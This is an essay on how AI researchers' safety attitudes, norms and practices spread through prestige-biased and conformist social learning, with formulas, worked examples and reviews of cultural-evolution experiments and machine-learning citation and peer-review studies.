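# Prestige and Conformity in the Spread of Safety Culture among AI Researchers

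## Safety culture and social learning among AI researchers

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and what they should do about it. Some think advanced systems could escape human control, while others think this worry distracts from ordinary engineering. Both sides have arguments, but much of what any researcher believes and does about risk comes from supervisors, colleagues, well-known researchers and the habits of the last place they worked.

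Safety culture is the shared attitudes, norms and routine practices that shape how a group handles the risks of its own work. Social learning means acquiring a belief or practice from other people instead of working it out alone. Anthropologists, biologists and psychologists study social learning under the name of cultural evolution, and they have built mathematical models of who copies whom. Two of their ideas, that people tend to copy prestigious individuals and that people tend to copy the majority, might together explain how safety culture spreads through AI research. Almost nobody has tested this explanation directly on AI researchers. The available evidence comes from surveys, interviews, the public record of what researchers and companies did, and experiments on other people.

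### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. Others used the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Its two components are the framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The panel stressed the response because it thought good procedures were not enough if staff carried them out mechanically.

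Attitudes are hard to inspect, so the panel proposed looking for visible signs, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they report errors even when there are no apparent consequences, and whether a good safety attitude earns respect among their peers. The panel expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this. The sign about peer respect is the closest to the theory of social learning, because it concerns whom people admire and for what. Otherwise the panel mostly treated safety culture as something that senior management passes down to staff. Researchers who study cultural evolution pay at least as much attention to what spreads between colleagues and between organisations.

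*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) applies the idea to AI, suggesting that auditors could assess a developer's safety culture much as IAEA teams visit nuclear sites and review their documents and procedures. The auditors would first have to decide what to look for. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), acknowledges that there is no universal definition and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here", which is about behaviour, and "a set of attitudes, beliefs or norms", which is mostly about what people think.

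### Attitudes, norms and practices

An attitude is what a person thinks, such as that safety research deserves more priority than it gets. A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group may or should do. In a lab with the right norms, an engineer can raise a risk in a meeting, or argue for delaying a release, without being penalized later. Practices are routines, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or publishing a report on its risks.

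Each of these can spread without the other two. A company could copy a rival's testing procedure by reading the published version, but that would not create the expectation that a bad test result can stop a launch.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. One of their cases is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned NASA that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died. Earlier flights had come back with eroded seals, but each safe return made the next approval easier, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues propose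 that AI companies document each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up a reporting line separate from the managers under pressure to ship.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy. They chose three disasters that investigators had documented exhaustively, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Still, the cases make it hard to treat a full set of procedures as proof of a healthy culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the related point that culture shapes which safety actions people regard as legitimate, so a company cannot install it as a separate component.

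Attitudes toward safety can change before norms and practices do. A researcher may privately think that safety deserves more priority but never mention it at work or do any safety research. This complicates measurement, because surveys mostly measure attitudes, while a company's published policies mostly record practices, or at least promised ones. Norms are harder to observe from outside and often become visible only when someone objects to something and colleagues react.

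### Three overlapping populations

The phrase "AI researchers" covers several groups of people. The broadest is the machine learning research community, which includes everyone in universities and companies who publishes at the field's main conferences. Many of them never work with the most capable models. A smaller group works at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs are now large employers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its headcount, for the end of September 2026, from the company's registration filing, but that figure includes all staff and so overstates the number of researchers by an unknown margin. A third group is specialists in AI safety, whose main job is to reduce the risks of AI. They work in universities,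 non-profit organisations, government institutes and the frontier labs.

The groups overlap, and their members sometimes write papers together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists as co-authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the university researchers Andrew Barto and Dawn Song, and staff of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. The economist Anton Korinek gives two affiliations, the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

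Frontier-lab and academic researchers overlap, but the two groups have different norms about what a person can say without losing face. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current employees of frontier labs and nine academics. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Everyone from the frontier labs reported regular internal discussions about AI improving itself, and one said that leaders raised concerns themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the subject little thought, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This difference in norms would exist even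 if the two groups privately held the same opinions.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, recruiting some through referrals and professional connections and finding others by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of them were already working on that subject, so the figure can't be used to estimate opinion across machine learning. Even a large survey of conference authors, though, may reveal little about what people inside a particular lab feel able to say.

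### How beliefs and practices spread

Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, describe cultural evolution as a process in which ideas, skills, attitudes and norms pass from person to person by social learning, and some versions spread more than others. Each version is a cultural variant, one of the alternative beliefs or practices that people can copy. "Safety research deserves more priority" and "safety research gets too much attention already" are both variants. Cultural evolution in this setting has nothing to do with genes, and it does not imply progress.

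The simplest case is random copying. If 30 of the 100 researchers in a department think safety deserves more priority, and each newcomer adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen colleague, about 30% of newcomers will hold that view. Its share then stays the same, apart from chance variation. Copying alone can push that share up or down only if people do not copy at random. Researchers call any departure from random copying a bias, a term that implies no blame. Four biases matter for safety culture.

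Content bias is a preference for an idea or practice because of what it says or does, regardless of who holds it. For example, a doctoral student might adopt a method for probing a model's weaknesses because it runs overnight on one machine, without knowing or caring who invented it. An argument can also spread this way because it is vivid or sound.

With success bias, people copy those whose results are visibly good. For example, a company might adopt a competitor's training method after noticing that the competitor's model resists attempts to trick it into giving dangerous instructions.

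Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people who receive respect and attention from others. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) describes prestige as an indirect cue that learners fall back on when they cannot see clearly who is succeeding, which is often the case. For example, someone choosing between two textbooks in an unfamiliar subject will probably take the one by a Nobel laureate. In AI research, a student with no settled view on the dangers of advanced systems may start to take those dangers seriously because a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has done so, even though the award was for something else.

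Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, define conformist transmission more strictly than the everyday sense of conformity. People must adopt the majority's behavior with a probability higher than the majority's share of the group. If 60% of a group behaves in a certain way, someone who copies a random member will do the same with a probability of 60%. Suppose six out of ten members of a team write up their failed safety tests. New recruits are conforming in this sense if they pick up the habit 75% of the time purely because most colleagues have it, but not if they pick it up 60% of the time.

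A researcher may adopt a well-known lab's safety technique for several reasons at once. They may like the technique, admire the lab's results, defer to its reputation, or notice that everyone else is using it.

None of the four favours concern over scepticism. A student can dismiss the risk because a laureate does, or because most of the department does. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism was cultural in academia, where people who do not criticise appear not to know enough. Other interviewees said that doubt about an intelligence explosion was widespread in Chinese AI research communities, though the evidence for this is very thin. Commentators are tempted to attribute the other side's views to social pressure and their own to the evidence, but how a belief spread does not determine whether it is true.

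### When copying makes sense

Nakata and colleagues describe a basic trade-off between learning for oneself, which gives current information but takes a lot of effort, and copying, which is easy but can pass on outdated information. In AI safety, checking for oneself is hard. To find out whether a frontier model would deceive the people supervising it, a researcher needs access to the model, computing power and probably months of work. Most of the machine learning community has no such access. Nobody can yet test some of the disputed questions, because they concern systems that do not exist.

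Choosing whom to copy also takes time and effort. A learner could watch every colleague for years to work out who is competent, but *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai*, a study of trust among herders, explains why this would be slow and error-prone. A single performance is an unreliable guide to competence. Prestige combines many observers' impressions of many performances, and a newcomer can recognize it almost immediately.

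This defence of deference holds only as long as some people keep checking the facts. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying at random need not leave people better off than learning for themselves. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have checked the facts recently. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another, and the information they pass on becomes outdated.

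Copying successful people creates a different problem when success is hard to judge. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who gathered data, built theories and borrowed parts of each other's theories. The simulated scientists could see how well a theory fitted the data collected so far, but not how well it matched the simulated world. They overrated their theories under every copying strategy, and more so when they favored theories that appeared successful. Communities with this success bias discarded bad explanations efficiently, but they explored a narrower range and missed better ones. Overrating also increased on harder problems. The results come only from simulated agents, and Louis and Dubova deliberately left out prestige because it is so hard to separate from success in real science. Still, success is also hard to judge in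 AI safety. A lab that has released ten models without a disaster may have excellent safeguards, or its models may have been too weak to do much damage, and a competitor that copies its procedures cannot easily tell which.

### Shared evidence as a rival explanation

If many AI researchers became more worried about their work within a year, they might have copied one another, or each might have independently drawn the same conclusion from the same new result. Anyone who claims that prestige or conformity changed researchers' opinions has to address the second possibility. It is a serious one in AI research because people in the field read the same papers and use the same models.

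The divide between labs and universities is hard to attribute to social learning, because other explanations could produce it even if no one copied their colleagues. A former frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that much of the divide came from first-hand experience. People inside the labs remembered what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and which arguments against further progress had turned out to be false. Lab participants also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. More sceptical interviewees pointed to money, since companies that answer to investors have reason to exaggerate what they can build.

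Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that observational data cannot separate homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties), social influence, and the effects of people's own traits from one another without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds environmental confounding, which arises because people who share ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. For example, two engineers on one team who become alarmed in the same month may have influenced each other, but they were probably also testing the same model, which could have alarmed each of them independently.

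Conformity produces an S-shaped curve when an analyst plots the chance of copying a variant against the variant's share of the population, but other processes can also produce one. Acerbi and colleagues simulated groups of 100 and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases without conformity. In one, everybody copied at random from the same five individuals. In the other, people preferred one of the two variants. Among researchers, such a preference could just be a response to better evidence.

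Evidence and copying can also both influence the same researcher. Nobody reads every paper, so colleagues partly determine which evidence a researcher sees. An expert's considered opinion is itself some evidence, so a person who becomes more concerned after a well-informed colleague does may be reasoning well. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know whether the researcher would have changed their mind after seeing the same result without knowing who else found it convincing. The informative cases are those in which people encounter the result or the endorsement without the other, for example when opinion shifts after a famous scientist speaks out in a month with no new findings, or when people who saw the findings but missed the speech shift just as far.

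## How prestige bias works and where it appears in machine learning

The main theory of prestige in cultural evolution comes from *The evolution of prestige* (2001), in which Henrich and Gil-White tried to explain why people freely respect others who have no power to demand it. They proposed that skilled people hold information that others want, and that learners defer to them in exchange for access to it. Learners help with projects, offer praise, give way in conversation and hang around. Prestige in this sense differs from dominance, the status of someone whom others obey out of fear. A head of research may have both, since staff can admire her papers and also know that she decides their promotions.

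*The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) describes how prestige could have evolved in three steps. Once our ancestors could copy each other in detail, those who chose carefully whom to copy had an advantage. Learners then competed for time with the best people to learn from, and offered deference to get it. Finally, onlookers began to use that deference to decide whom to copy, which is prestige bias. According to the theory, it should appear mainly among people who are inexperienced or who are watching something that is hard to judge.

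The theory also predicts that people will copy more than they need to. Henrich and colleagues imagine a learner studying the best hunter in the community, who leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before shooting and puts charcoal on his face. The learner cannot tell which of these habits helps, so she copies most of them. Similarly, a doctoral student who admires a researcher's papers may pick up the researcher's writing style, choice of problems and opinion about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, without asking which of these made the papers good.

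### What learners look at

Researchers divide the signs of prestige into two kinds. A first-order cue is something about the person, such as a title, an award like the Turing Award, an employer or a confident manner. A second-order cue is how other people treat that person, such as whether they watch or copy them and how often they cite them. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, note that first-order cues are quick to read but unreliable, partly because people can fake some of them, such as confidence. Second-order cues are harder to fake and stay up to date.

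Only second-order cues, such as citation counts, get stronger when people act on them. A reader who picks a paper because 500 others have cited it, and then cites it too, raises the count to 501 for the next reader. An award, by contrast, stays the same however many students defer to the winner. Two equally good researchers could therefore end up with very different levels of prestige if one of them had a lucky start.

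Prestige is a useful guide only if it goes with competence, and the evidence that it does is patchy. In the studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, hunters' reputations among the Hadza of Tanzania predicted their aim, their strength with a bow and their knowledge of animal calls, but not their eyesight. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, one study found no link between knowing medicinal plants and being regarded as an important man. In another Tsimane' study, which may be the most instructive for a fast-moving field, people went on respecting a skill after it had stopped being much use. Good hunters were still respected, but their opinions carried no extra weight in village disputes, where schooling and fluent Spanish now counted for more.

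### How much difference prestige makes

Nakata and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They give each person k a prestige value v, and set the chance that a learner copies that person at

qₖ = vₖ^ξ / Σⱼ vⱼ^ξ

The numerator is the person's prestige raised to the power ξ (xi). The denominator adds up the same quantity for everyone in the group, so the probabilities sum to one. The exponent ξ measures how strongly learners favour prestige. At ξ = 0 every term equals 1, so learners copy at random.

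In a field where ten people have a prestige of 10 and ninety have a prestige of 1, the proportions Nakata and colleagues used, the ten receive 53% of all copying at ξ = 1, because they contribute 100 of the total weight of 190. At ξ = 2, each of the ten has a weight of 100, and their share rises to 1,000/1,090, or 92%.

The effect on opinion depends on what the ten think. Suppose eight of them want safety research to have more priority, and so do 27 of the other 90. Supporters are then a minority, at 35 in 100.

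| Strength of prestige bias (ξ) | Share of copying that goes to the ten | Chance that a newcomer copies a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 53% | 56% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% |

Newcomers are now more likely to pick up the minority view than the majority one, though nobody has offered a new argument. If only two of the ten held the minority view, with the same 35 supporters overall, the chance of a newcomer picking it up would fall to 28% at ξ = 1 and 21% at ξ = 2. If the ten were split in the same proportions as everybody else, prestige bias would not change average opinion. A claim that concern about AI spread through prestige therefore needs evidence that prestigious people were more concerned than the rest to begin with.

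Nakata and colleagues then simulated 100 agents over 1,000 rounds of copying, with ξ between 0 and 1. The agents chose between two equally good variants and occasionally switched at random. In one version, ten agents had high prestige throughout, to represent first-order cues. In the other, all agents started equal, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had copied it.

When random switching was rare, one variant soon spread to nearly the whole group in both versions, and the other occasionally replaced it. When random switching was more common, at 1% a round, neither variant dominated for long with fixed prestige, whereas with second-order cues one variant would dominate for a time and then abruptly give way to the other. At ξ = 1, more than 80% of the group could change variants in a single round.

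The swings happened because second-order prestige piled up on very few agents. If one agent holds most of the prestige, most of the group follows when it switches, whereas a switch by one of ten equals has little effect. Nakata and colleagues think this inequality matters more than the feedback itself, and that a fixed but very uneven distribution of prestige could produce similar swings. They also concede that prestige in their second version tended to settle on one agent and stay there, which is unrealistic. They suggest that frequent random switching represents matters on which people don't much care what they do. Views on AI risk may be like that for a researcher who has hardly thought about the subject, but surely not for one who has worked on it for ten years, so sudden swings are more plausible in the wider machine learning community than among specialists.

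### When people rely on prestige

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested when people use prestige. They recruited 269 people to answer 100 two-choice questions online, in groups of up to ten. The questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects, and anyone who scored over 85% won a $20 bonus. On any question, players could copy another player's answer instead of giving their own. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions, not a score made up by the experimenters.

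In one condition, players could see each other's scores while they built up these counts, but for the last 60 questions they had to choose between seeing prestige and seeing a meaningless ID number. They clearly preferred prestige. In another condition, the scores remained available, and players preferred the scores. In a control condition, players had only ever seen ID numbers, so prestige was uninformative, and they showed no reliable preference for it. When players looked at informative prestige counts, they chose the most-copied person's answer 97.6% of the time.

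Prestige did the players little measurable good, though they did not follow the crowd blindly. They averaged 69.7% with useful prestige and 66.9% in the control condition, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, partly because most people hardly copied. The three best players all happened to be in the control condition, where nobody could see how good they were, so others copied them only two, three and five times.

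AI safety looks more like the control condition than the others, because success in it is hard to judge. But the players in that condition had been through the first round themselves and knew that the counts meant little. A researcher who sees that a colleague has 200,000 followers has no such inside knowledge. Some evidence also suggests that people rely too much on prestige. In an earlier experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, people designing virtual arrowheads paid about as much attention to how long others had looked at a design as to its score, even though viewing times were unrelated to success.

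Unlike quiz questions, many of the questions people argue about in AI have no right answer, or none yet. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, studied a policy question instead: whether schools should replace textbooks with tablet computers. Their 192 British participants read arguments for and against, attributed to sources who differed in prestige and in the relevance of their expertise. Each person wrote down what they remembered, and the next person in a chain of four read that version. Neither the source's prestige nor the relevance of their expertise reliably affected how much of the argument was passed on.

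*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports a small effect of prestige on memory. When the speaker's accent signalled prestige, listeners were 15% more likely to recall a given part of a story, and every kind of content bias in the experiment had a larger effect. This counts against the idea that a famous name will spread an argument across a field, but the experiment measured memory, and people can forget the details of an argument and still be persuaded by it.

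### Prestige outside its own field

Henrich and Gil-White give mixed answers on whether prestige in one subject carries over to others. Early in their paper, they suggest that people who don't care about hockey give no special deference to an excellent hockey player, but later they write that prestigious people have influence beyond their expertise.

Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this on 397 people using the same kind of quiz. After 60 questions, players who wanted to copy could choose which measure of prestige to see. They most preferred to know how often others had copied a person on the current topic, followed by the count for all topics together, the count for a different topic, and a random number. The researchers estimated that players chose the better cue about 90% of the time or more in each comparison. Players preferred the current-topic count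 even though it was based on only 15 questions, compared with 60 for the overall count. When the only cues available were a different topic's count and a random number, they copied on 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other conditions.

Outside the laboratory, prestige in one domain seems to carry over more readily to others. Henrich and colleagues report that villagers in Fiji were seven times as willing to learn about growing yams from the person they considered the best yam grower, and two to three times as willing to learn from that person about fishing and medicinal plants. Researchers disagree about how to interpret an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another. Jiménez and Mesoudi say the children followed the favoured adult only in the kind of task where they had seen that adult receive attention, while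 Henrich and colleagues say the effect extended to other tasks, though more weakly.

Suppose a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems, warns that AI will do great harm to society, or says that such warnings are nonsense. The pioneer's prestige comes from work closely related to the question of what neural networks will be able to do in five years, but a safety engineer or a political scientist may be a better guide to whether companies will cut corners or governments will react in time. Most public statements about AI risk mix the two kinds of claim, so listeners have to decide for themselves how much of the pioneer's expertise applies.

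Brand and colleagues suspect that people are bad at telling which expert to ask in fields they don't know. Someone outside science may treat a physicist and a biologist as interchangeable "scientists", while another scientist would know whom to ask. By that reasoning, a pioneer's views on social risk should sway journalists and ministers more than they sway other machine learning researchers. They should sway safety specialists least, because those specialists have narrower experts to defer to. But the quiz players also relied on prestige from another topic when they had nothing better to go on, and most researchers may be in that position on the question of catastrophe. If so, the pioneers' prestige would influence even their peers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree about the danger, so their prestige would not all push in the same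 direction.

### Copying costly behaviour

Adopting an admired person's opinion is easy, but safety practices take time and effort, and much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, an engineer who writes up a failed safety test gives up an afternoon so that colleagues can avoid the same mistake. Henrich and colleagues built a model to test whether prestige could spread such behaviour.

In the model, people work in groups, each with one prestigious leader. Each cooperator bears a cost c and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader with probability p, and otherwise does what they learned when young. The next generation copies people in proportion to how well they did.

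Cooperators should do worse here, because freeloaders get the same share of the benefits without the effort. Copying can reverse this by grouping cooperators together. Suppose that writing up a failed test takes 1 unit of effort and brings 5 units of benefit, shared equally across a large team. One person in five has the habit, leaders included, and members copy their leader with probability p = 0.5. If the leader writes reports, half the team copies her and a fifth of the rest would have done it anyway, so 60% write them. If she doesn't, only 10% do. Each member therefore receives 3 units of benefit in a team whose leader writes reports and 0.5 in a team whose leader doesn't. Across all teams, 60% of writers have a leader who writes reports, compared with 10% of non-writers. After subtracting the effort of writing, writers average 1 unit and non-writers 0.75, so the habit spreads.

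For large groups, the general condition is that p² × b must exceed c, where p² is the chance that two followers have both copied the leader. If p is 0.5, the benefit must be more than four times the cost, while at 0.7 about twice the cost is enough. Followers are just as ready to copy a leader who does not cooperate, so an admired researcher who skips the tests does corresponding damage.

The result also depends on whether copied habits last. If only a fraction s of them last, the condition becomes s × p² × b > c, and if none do, cooperation cannot spread in a large group. In this model, staff who fill in reports to please an admired director, and stop when she leaves, add nothing to the safety culture. That fits the nuclear safety panel's worry about staff who carry out good procedures mechanically.

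Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which some players received gold stars and applause, supposedly for doing well in a trivia contest but actually at random. Pairs then played a game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Players without a star copied a starred first mover 45% of the time, while starred players copied an unstarred first mover 30% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because starred players were less willing to follow anyone, since the followers differed between the two cases as well as the leaders. Pairs in which the starred player went first earned 80% more.

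The model leaves out competition between leaders for followers, which Henrich and colleagues consider one of its most important gaps. The gap is large for AI research because the people others admire often work for rival companies.

### Evidence from machine learning

Public programming contests in MATLAB, where contestants can see scores and copy each other's code, are a close parallel to machine learning. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* reports that contestants who had held the lead influenced later entries more than others did, even with entries that did not take the lead. This held after adjusting for each entry's performance, so contestants were giving extra weight to the author's name even though they could see the scores. Former leaders also kept this influence in later contests that they never led.

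In machine learning, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post links to new papers on X. The researchers gathered over 8,000 papers that one or both had shared, and matched them with unshared papers from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches, and those Komatsuzaki shared had 31, against 12. In the 939 pairs with available review scores, reviewers had rated the shared and unshared papers about equally.

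The two influencers may just be good at picking papers that will do well. Weissburg and colleagues tried to account for this by using review scores to adjust for qualities they could not observe, such as novelty. Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to rank in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to rank in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still above zero. The adjustment works only if reviewers notice the same qualities that attract citations, and hype is an obvious exception. Weissburg and colleagues also acknowledge that randomised trials in other fields found no significant effect of tweets on citations, though they point out that machine learning researchers use X much more.

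Even if the posts caused the extra citations, prestige may not be the reason. A researcher may cite a paper because she happened to see it, and might have cited it even if a stranger had posted it. To separate the effect of prestige from that of visibility, someone would have to show the same papers to similar groups of readers, with posts from a famous name for one group and an unknown name for the other.

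Peer review comes closer to that test, because conferences have sometimes shown reviewers the authors' names and sometimes hidden them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, began hiding them in 2018. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 submissions and reports that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the change. Authors in other fields may have noticed the same bias. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) reports that, across 128,454 articles in *Nature*-branded journals, authors from less prestigious institutions were more likely to choose to hide their names.

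Hiding names only partly conceals who wrote a paper. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that reviewers often recognise senior authors anyway, and many machine learning researchers post their papers online before review begins. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 to compare papers whose authors a reviewer could have looked up online with papers that had not appeared there before the decisions. They also sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige.

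Between the bottom prestige tier and the top, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by about 0.45 points when the authors' names were hidden and by about 0.64 when a reviewer could have found them. Most of the advantage therefore remained when reviewers could not easily identify the authors, and it may just mean that prestigious institutions produce better papers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference of about 0.19 points to visible reputation. When they counted only the first author's institution, the difference shrank to 0.06, which could be chance. Authors also chose whether to post early, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The effect was small but concentrated among borderline papers, where a fraction of a point can decide acceptance.

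Zhao and colleagues then had five AI models review 600 of the papers, changing only a line about the author. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations instead of a little-known one. The quality of the papers therefore cannot explain the rise. Human reviewers might react more or less strongly to the same line.

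These studies measure what people notice, reuse or approve, not what researchers believe about safety. People cite papers they disagree with, and a reviewer can favor a famous author's work on image recognition without adopting that author's view of catastrophic risk. The evidence makes it plausible that a famous author's name would bring a safety paper more readers, but it doesn't show how many of them would change their minds.

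People who accept a surprising claim out of deference may find it hard to convince others of it. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* reports experiments in which such people struggled to do so, partly because they did not mention the authority they had relied on. Similarly, members of an internet forum who supported vaccination argued mostly from personal experience, although they had presumably trusted doctors or scientists in the first place. A researcher who started to worry about AI because a Turing Award winner did may likewise not mention the winner to colleagues, and give them weaker reasons than the one that changed the researcher's own mind.

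## Conformity, misjudged majorities and tipping points

Copying by prestige requires knowing who holds a view, while conforming requires knowing only how many people hold it. In conformist transmission, people adopt the majority view at a rate higher than its share of the population. Over time, even a small excess can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity and protect it against newcomers who disagree. Conformity also means that researchers who misjudge their colleagues' views could end up changing the views of the field.

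### The conformity formula

Kunst and Mesoudi express conformity in a single equation. Suppose everyone holds either view A or view B, and a share x of them hold A. Someone choosing between the two adopts A with probability

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

The numerator is A's share, x, raised to the power f, and the denominator adds the same quantity for B. The exponent f measures the strength of conformity. At f = 1 the denominator is x + (1 − x), which equals 1, so P(A) is x. This is random copying, and the shares change only by chance. When f is above 1, the majority view makes up a larger share of new holders than of existing ones.

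The effect is easier to follow in odds. If 60% of a group hold A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and each round of copying raises the odds to the power f. At f = 2, the share holding A rises to 69% after one round (odds of 2.25), 84% after two (about 5.1) and 96% after three (about 25.6).

| Strength of conformity (f) | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
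| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Even at f = 1.1, the majority view eventually becomes nearly unanimous, though it takes 22 rounds to reach 96%. A view that starts at 40% declines at the same rate. Two labs that began with 60% and 40% support for some safety practice would therefore be at 96% and 4% after three rounds at f = 2, even if their staff were equally prone to conform and had the same evidence. Kunst and Mesoudi also point out that conformity maintains such differences. A few newcomers with the rival view shift the balance slightly, but conformity reverses the shift unless so many arrive that they become the majority.

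In this model everyone makes a new choice each round, but a research field changes more slowly. If newcomers replaced a tenth of the researchers each year and conformed at f = 2, while everyone else kept their views, a 60% majority would grow to only about 61% in the first year.

Some people instead favour the rarer variant, a tendency Kunst and Mesoudi call anti-conformity. They suggest that low-status members of a majority may do this to learn something useful that most others don't know. Research rewards originality, so a doctoral student might choose an unfashionable problem but still share the department's opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

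### Do people conform this strongly?

Researchers disagree about whether f is usually above 1. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) tested this at Edinburgh Zoo in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*. They put out blank cards and coloured pencils and invited visitors to answer questions about the zoo's research centre, in words or drawings, for the chance to win a small prize. A board above the desk displayed 16 earlier answers. They varied the share of written answers on the board from none to all, in steps of a quarter, and analysed 738 cards after discarding those that showed little effort.

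The board clearly influenced visitors. On average they wrote 38% of their answers when it showed only drawings, 69% when it showed an even mixture, and over 90% when it showed only writing. The share of written answers rose almost in a straight line with the share of writing on the board. The slight curve suggested weak conformity, in which people favour the majority's choice but with a probability below the majority's share. This corresponds to an f between 0 and 1 in the formula, which pulls a majority back towards an even split. Claidière and colleagues found no sign of the stronger kind.

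The visitors also liked writing more than drawing. Claidière and colleagues calculated that if each session's answers had supplied the next session's board, writing would have risen from nothing to about 80%. A modest preference can therefore produce a large majority through ordinary copying, even without an f above 1. Support for more safety work could grow in the same way if AI researchers found the arguments for it slightly more persuasive than the arguments against it.

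Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, take the opposite view. They describe the older evidence as mixed but say that more recent studies have consistently found conformist transmission. In one, adults judged rotated shapes, saw the rest of their group's answers, and could then change their own. They conformed in the strict sense, particularly when they saw more than ten other people's answers. Kunst and Mesoudi likewise think that most people conform this way when a task is uncertain.

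Both results may be right, because the tasks were different. A question about a rotated shape has a correct answer, and a large majority is good evidence for it, but there is no correct choice between drawing a monkey and describing one. Claidière and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on why people conform. People sometimes follow a majority because it may be right, and sometimes because they want approval or fear punishment, even when they think the majority is wrong. Strict conformity may occur mainly in the second situation, which the zoo experiment did not test. AI researchers face both situations. An engineer may not know whether a safety test is good enough and trust colleagues' judgment, or may think it inadequate and keep quiet because dissent can have bad consequences.

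Nobody has measured f for AI researchers. A study could record newcomers' opinions before they joined a group and again a year later, along with the share of the group who held each opinion. In the formula, the log odds of adopting a view are f times the log odds in the group, so f would be the slope of a line fitted to the data. The investigators would still have to rule out shared evidence as the reason for any change.

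### The majority people perceive

People conform to the majority they can see, which is often a local one. Kunst and Mesoudi cite evidence that immigrants' values shift less towards those of the wider society when they live among many people of their own background. Suppose that 30% of machine learning researchers think their field neglects safety, but 70% of one research group do. At f = 2, a newcomer who looked at the whole field would have a 16% chance of adopting that view, while one who looked only at the group would have an 84% chance.

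Some people are also more visible than others. Morgan and colleagues distinguish between counting the individuals who do something and counting the instances of it. If the people who hold view A express it r times as often as others express B, somebody who counts instances will perceive A's share as

xr / (xr + 1 − x)

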